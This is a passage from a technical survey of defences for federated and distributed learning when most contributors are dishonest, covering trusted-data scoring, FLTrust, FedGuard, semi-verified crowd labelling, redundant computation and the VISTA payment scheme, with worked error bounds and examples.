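The theorem requires p to be more than 8/α. Let σ² be the largest variance of a single example's gradient in any direction. If each contributor has N examples and the number of contributors grows in proportion to d/α, the squared error is of order

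(σ²/α) · (1/v + 1/N)

Liu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound assumes that the remaining honest reports are a representative sample. If attackers can see all the reports before choosing which to corrupt, 1/N becomes 1/(αN).

Training on the verified data alone would give a gradient with a squared error of about σ²d/v. Suppose σ is 1, the model has a million parameters (d), the server has 1,000 verified examples (v), and 20% of contributors are honest. The squared error from the verified data alone is then about 1,000. With ten million contributors holding 10,000 examples each, the theorem guarantees a squared error of at most about 0.4. With only 500 such contributors, that bound rises to about 2,500, so the server would have a better guarantee using only its verified data.

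In the experiments, 400 of 500 contributors were dishonest and the server had 50 clean examples. The method matched earlier ones on a regression problem with 20 parameters and beat them with 50 and 100. It also did better than training on the clean examples alone. The experiments used p = 5, although the theorem requires p to be more than 40 when a fifth of contributors are honest. They tested only two attacks, random noise and reversed gradients.

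### Scoring each report

A simpler approach is to test each report on trusted data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server draw a few fresh examples after the reports arrive and give each report V the score

loss before the update − loss after the update − ρ · ‖V‖²

where the update uses V alone and ρ is a small constant that penalises long vectors. The server prepares for f̂ dishonest contributors by averaging the n − f̂ reports with the highest scores. If at most f̂ contributors are dishonest, there are at least n − f̂ honest reports, so the best-scoring report does at least as well as the best honest one, the second-best at least as well as the second-best honest one, and so on. A dishonest report can enter the average only if it appears about as useful as an honest one.

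Xie and colleagues proved that training converges with as few as one honest contributor, apart from an error floor of order

(f̂ − f + 1)(n − f) / (n − f̂)²

times the variance of an honest gradient. With 20 contributors, 12 of them dishonest, this factor is 0.125 if the server sets f̂ to 12 and 2.5 if it sets f̂ to 16. The theorem does not need an honest majority, but it does need a trustworthy upper limit on f and a scoring loss that is correct on average.

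A server with an endless supply of fresh examples could train without any contributors, so the benefit is mainly in computation. In the experiments, 20 contributors each computed a gradient on 100 photographs per round, while the server measured the loss on four. If the server has only a fixed set of v examples, Liu and colleagues put the error of this approach at order

σ · √(d/(αv)) + σ · √(d/(αN))

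The first term alone is at least as large as the error from training on the trusted set, σ√(d/v). The scores may work well in practice, but the contributors do not improve the guarantee under this bound.

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares directions instead of losses. The server computes its own update, g₀, from a small trusted dataset. It gives each report a trust score equal to the cosine of its angle with g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales every report to the length of g₀ and averages the reports, weighted by their scores. In the experiments, with fewer than 100 trusted examples, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training without an attack, even when 40% to 60% of contributors were dishonest and used attacks designed against it. On one digit-recognition task, the error rate stayed at 4% with 60% of contributors dishonest.

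Dishonest contributors still influence the result in directions where the trusted data provide no information. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0) and the true gradient points along (1, 1). Four honest contributors report (1, 1) and six dishonest ones report (1, −1). All ten reports are at 45 degrees to g₀, so they get equal scores, and the result is (0.71, −0.14). The second parameter moves the wrong way, whereas training on the trusted data alone would have left it unchanged.

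Several newer methods build on these ideas. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* proves a bound on the gap between its method's final loss and the best possible loss. *FedGreed* (2025) also selects contributors by their loss on trusted data, and does not require knowing how many are dishonest. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) computes its reference direction by taking several training steps on the trusted data.

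### A defence supported only by experiments

*FedGuard* has no theorem, but its experiments had the largest dishonest majorities. The server sends a small clean dataset to every contributor, who must include it in training. It also trains its own models on this dataset, some normally and some under known attacks, and uses them to train a detector. The detector examines how confident each contributor's model is on the clean examples, and the server excludes models that look corrupted.

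With 27 of 30 contributors dishonest and seven kinds of attack in every round, accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.2% when contributors had similar data and 92.9% when their data differed greatly. FLTrust, using the same trusted data, reached 26.2% and 27.4% respectively.

The experiments did not include a model trained on the clean set alone, but the set's size gives a rough limit on how accurate such a model could be. The clean set was 0.01% of the data, or about seven digit images, so at least three of the ten digits were missing. A model trained only on those images could hardly exceed 70% accuracy, so most of the accuracy beyond that must have come from contributors. The clean set's small size also helps explain why FLTrust did so much worse than in the FLTrust paper's experiments.

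However, the server trained the detector on known kinds of attacks, and none of the seven attacks in the test was designed to evade it. Every contributor receives the clean examples, so an attacker could try to build a model that behaves normally on them and badly elsewhere.

### When the trusted data are biased

If the trusted data are unrepresentative, a server that uses them to choose from a list of candidate answers will pick one that reflects their bias. Suppose the honest average is 0 but the trusted points centre on 5. Attackers who know this can create a false group at 5, and the server will choose it however many trusted points it collects.

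The method from Liu and colleagues limits this damage because it uses verified data in only a few directions. The bias adds no more error than it would if the server trained on the verified data alone. But attackers can influence which directions the method uses by spreading their reports along the ones they choose.

Scoring methods can also exclude honest contributors. In the earlier hospital example, the gradient was 1 on scans of the common disease, and the specialist hospital sent −3.5. If the trusted set contains only the common disease, the specialist's report has the opposite sign to the server's and gets a trust score of zero. Removing wrong labels from the trusted set would not fix this, because the set would still lack other kinds of patient. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well if the trusted data do not differ too much from the overall training data.

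### Crowds with mostly dishonest workers

A few verified labels can also make it possible to learn from a crowd of annotators without an honest majority. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, rely on the fact that dishonest annotators cannot produce an overwhelming majority for a wrong answer. If 20% of annotators are honest and never make mistakes, and each question has two possible answers, a wrong answer can get at most 80% of the votes, so any answer with more than 80% must be right.

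If neither answer gets that many, the developer looks up the correct one and removes everyone who got it wrong. This removes at least 20% of the workers, all of them dishonest, and raises the honest share to at least 25%. The next disputed question raises it to at least 33%, the third to 50% and the fourth to 100%. The dishonest workers can avoid removal only by letting the correct answer reach the threshold. In general, if a share α of the workers is honest, the developer has to verify at most 1/α − 1 labels.

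Zeng and Shen extend this argument to honest workers who make occasional mistakes. They prove that the number of verified labels needed depends on the honest share, but not on how many items the crowd labels or how accurate the final classifier has to be. Training on verified labels alone would take far more, since a classifier with 100 adjustable weights needs on the order of 46,000 correct labels for an error of 1%, omitting a constant factor.

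The theorem requires honest workers' error rate on every item to be below α/16, where α is the honest share of workers. If 20% of workers are honest, they must be right more than 98.75% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the items are genuine and that each has a correct label.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider raters who each judge only r items, chosen at random. Suppose r is 2, every item is either good or bad, and 30% of raters are honest and accurate. Each pair of items has four possible patterns of answers, and the true one gets at least 30% of the votes. The other three share at most 70%, so at least one of them gets less than 25%, and the server can rule it out. Combining the results from all the pairs leaves a limited number of substantially different solutions, and a fixed number of verified items is enough to choose among them.

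If honest raters are wrong with probability p, the method works when

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each rater judges ten items and honest raters make no mistakes, an honest share of just over 1 in 1,024 is enough. At exactly 1 in 1,024, dishonest raters can make every pattern of ratings equally common, so the ratings contain no information. The method recovers most but not all items, and the number of raters it needs grows roughly as the number of items to the power r, where r is the number of items each rater judges. For 1,000 items, that is on the order of a million raters if each judges two items, and 10³⁰ if each judges ten.

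Meister and Valiant point out that, with verified ratings from a few students, a company could recover students' preferences from a survey that never recorded who was a student. A developer could therefore choose whose preferences to learn when honest people disagree.

### Checking the work

If the server holds the training data and contributors only supply computing power, someone else can reproduce the right answer to every task. DRACO, a 2018 method that Xie and colleagues mention, uses coding theory to exploit this. The simplest code is repetition. If at most f contributors are dishonest, the server divides contributors into groups of 2f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same examples. Honest members are a majority of every group, so the gradient that most members return is correct.

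The result is exact, with no error floor, and differences between examples do no harm because the server compares only answers to the same task. But every gradient takes 2f + 1 times as much work, or 21 times if ten contributors may be dishonest. Honest machines must also produce identical results, or the server has to allow for rounding. Each group needs 2f + 1 members, so n must be at least that large, which means repetition alone still requires an honest majority.

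A group needs fewer honest members to detect an error than to correct it. If at least one member is honest, any false answer causes a disagreement. The server can then recompute the task itself and remove everyone who was wrong. Each recomputation exposes at least one dishonest contributor, so 80 dishonest contributors can force at most 80 recomputations in the whole run. This limit no longer holds if one party can keep registering new identities.

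In *Supervised Distributed Computing*, Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues (2026) have workers check results. A reliable supervisor divides a computation into tasks, some of which need the results of others. A reliable source supplies the input, and a reliable target collects the output. Most workers may be dishonest, but checking a result must take much less work than computing it. For example, checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it.

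With such a check, a single correct result is enough, no matter how many false ones come with it. Suppose 80% of workers are dishonest and there are 1,000 tasks. With 52 randomly chosen workers per task, the chance that at least one task has no honest worker is about 1%. But if all 52 worked at once, about ten honest workers would do the same calculation for each task.

Augustine and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by assigning the workers to a task one after another. Each new worker follows three steps:

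1. It checks results from workers recently assigned to the same task. If one is correct, it keeps that result and does no computation.
2. Otherwise, it collects results for the earlier tasks on which its own depends, and checks those.
3. If it finds a correct result for each, it computes its task and passes the result on.

This approach provably succeeds with high probability for any fixed dishonest share below 100%, while its earlier version could tolerate only a small share. As the number of tasks grows, the average number of honest workers who compute each task approaches one. The proof assumes that attackers cannot predict which workers the supervisor will choose and that a check that takes little computation is available. Applying the theorem to model training would require such a check for gradients.

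Like the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier, these methods cannot detect false private data. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that in federated learning the server sees neither the contributors' data nor how they compute on it. The server cannot give a hospital's task to someone else without also sharing the hospital's records. Even if the records were shared, a second contributor using the same mislabelled scans would get the same gradient.

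### Paying for agreement

*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that can neither compute gradients nor check them, such as a blockchain program that hires anonymous machines. Every machine computes the gradient of the same loss, and honest reports differ from the true gradient by at most Δ. In each round, the server announces a threshold η and accepts the reports only if they are all within ηΔ of one another. If it accepts them, it pays every machine and updates the model. Otherwise it pays no one and leaves the model unchanged.

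As long as at least one contributor is honest, every accepted report is within ηΔ of an honest one, and so within (η + 1)Δ of the true gradient, even if every other contributor is lying. An attacker cannot outvote the honest contributor by adding identities, because the server does not count votes.

A dishonest contributor who wants both to cause errors and to get paid has to limit its lies, because a larger lie is more likely to cause a rejection. For the server, a higher acceptance threshold means fewer rejections but less accurate updates. VISTA starts with a high threshold, when the gradient is large and errors matter less, and lowers it as training proceeds. It is designed to keep the expected squared error at a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. The threshold never falls below 2, because two honest reports can be 2Δ apart. Once it reaches 2, the server shrinks its training steps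 instead.

For a smooth loss, Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds is of order

ln T / √T

Omitting constants, this is 0.09 for 10,000 rounds and 0.014 for a million. It tends to zero, so there is no error floor. The rate matches that of ordinary training with random samples, except for a logarithmic factor.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions about the attackers. They must want payment and consider only the current round, and the server must know how they will respond to each threshold. The server also needs to know the length of the true gradient before each round. In practice, it estimates this length from past updates. Accepted estimates must be unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues justify this assumption with earlier work showing that attackers who consider only the current round do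 best by adding symmetric noise.

An attacker who plans ahead can break the last assumption without losing any reward. Suppose there is one parameter, one honest contributor and one attacker, Δ is 1 and the threshold is 2. The attacker knows the true gradient, as the model assumes, and always reports that value plus 1. The honest report is at most 1 from the true gradient, so the two reports are never more than 2 apart and the server always accepts. If the server averages them, its estimate is 0.5 too high on average in every round, and training settles where the true gradient is −0.5. Adding or subtracting 1 at random would earn the same reward and cause the same expected squared error in each round, but those errors would average out. An attacker with even a slight interest in lasting damage would therefore prefer the constant lie. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave such attackers to future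 work.

Their main experiments used one honest and one dishonest contributor, because the attacker's best strategy is unknown for larger groups when reports are vectors. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and one with 11 million parameters on small photographs, for 5,000 rounds each. VISTA reduced the training loss more than any fixed threshold they tried. A simpler test, with one parameter and up to nine dishonest contributors out of ten, showed the same pattern. In all these tests, the attackers behaved as the theory assumes.

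A saboteur who doesn't care about payment can stop training by sending a wildly different report in every round, which makes the server reject every round. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the probability of acceptance never falls below some positive minimum. The bound is inversely proportional to that minimum, so it becomes infinite if the minimum is zero.

One saboteur among 100 contributors is enough to stop the run, whereas the median gives a bounded error even with 49. A rejection shows only that some reports disagree, so when most contributors may be dishonest, the server cannot tell whom to expel. Honest contributors also aren't paid for rejected rounds, and may leave. The scheme therefore works only if every dishonest contributor values the payment more than stopping the run.
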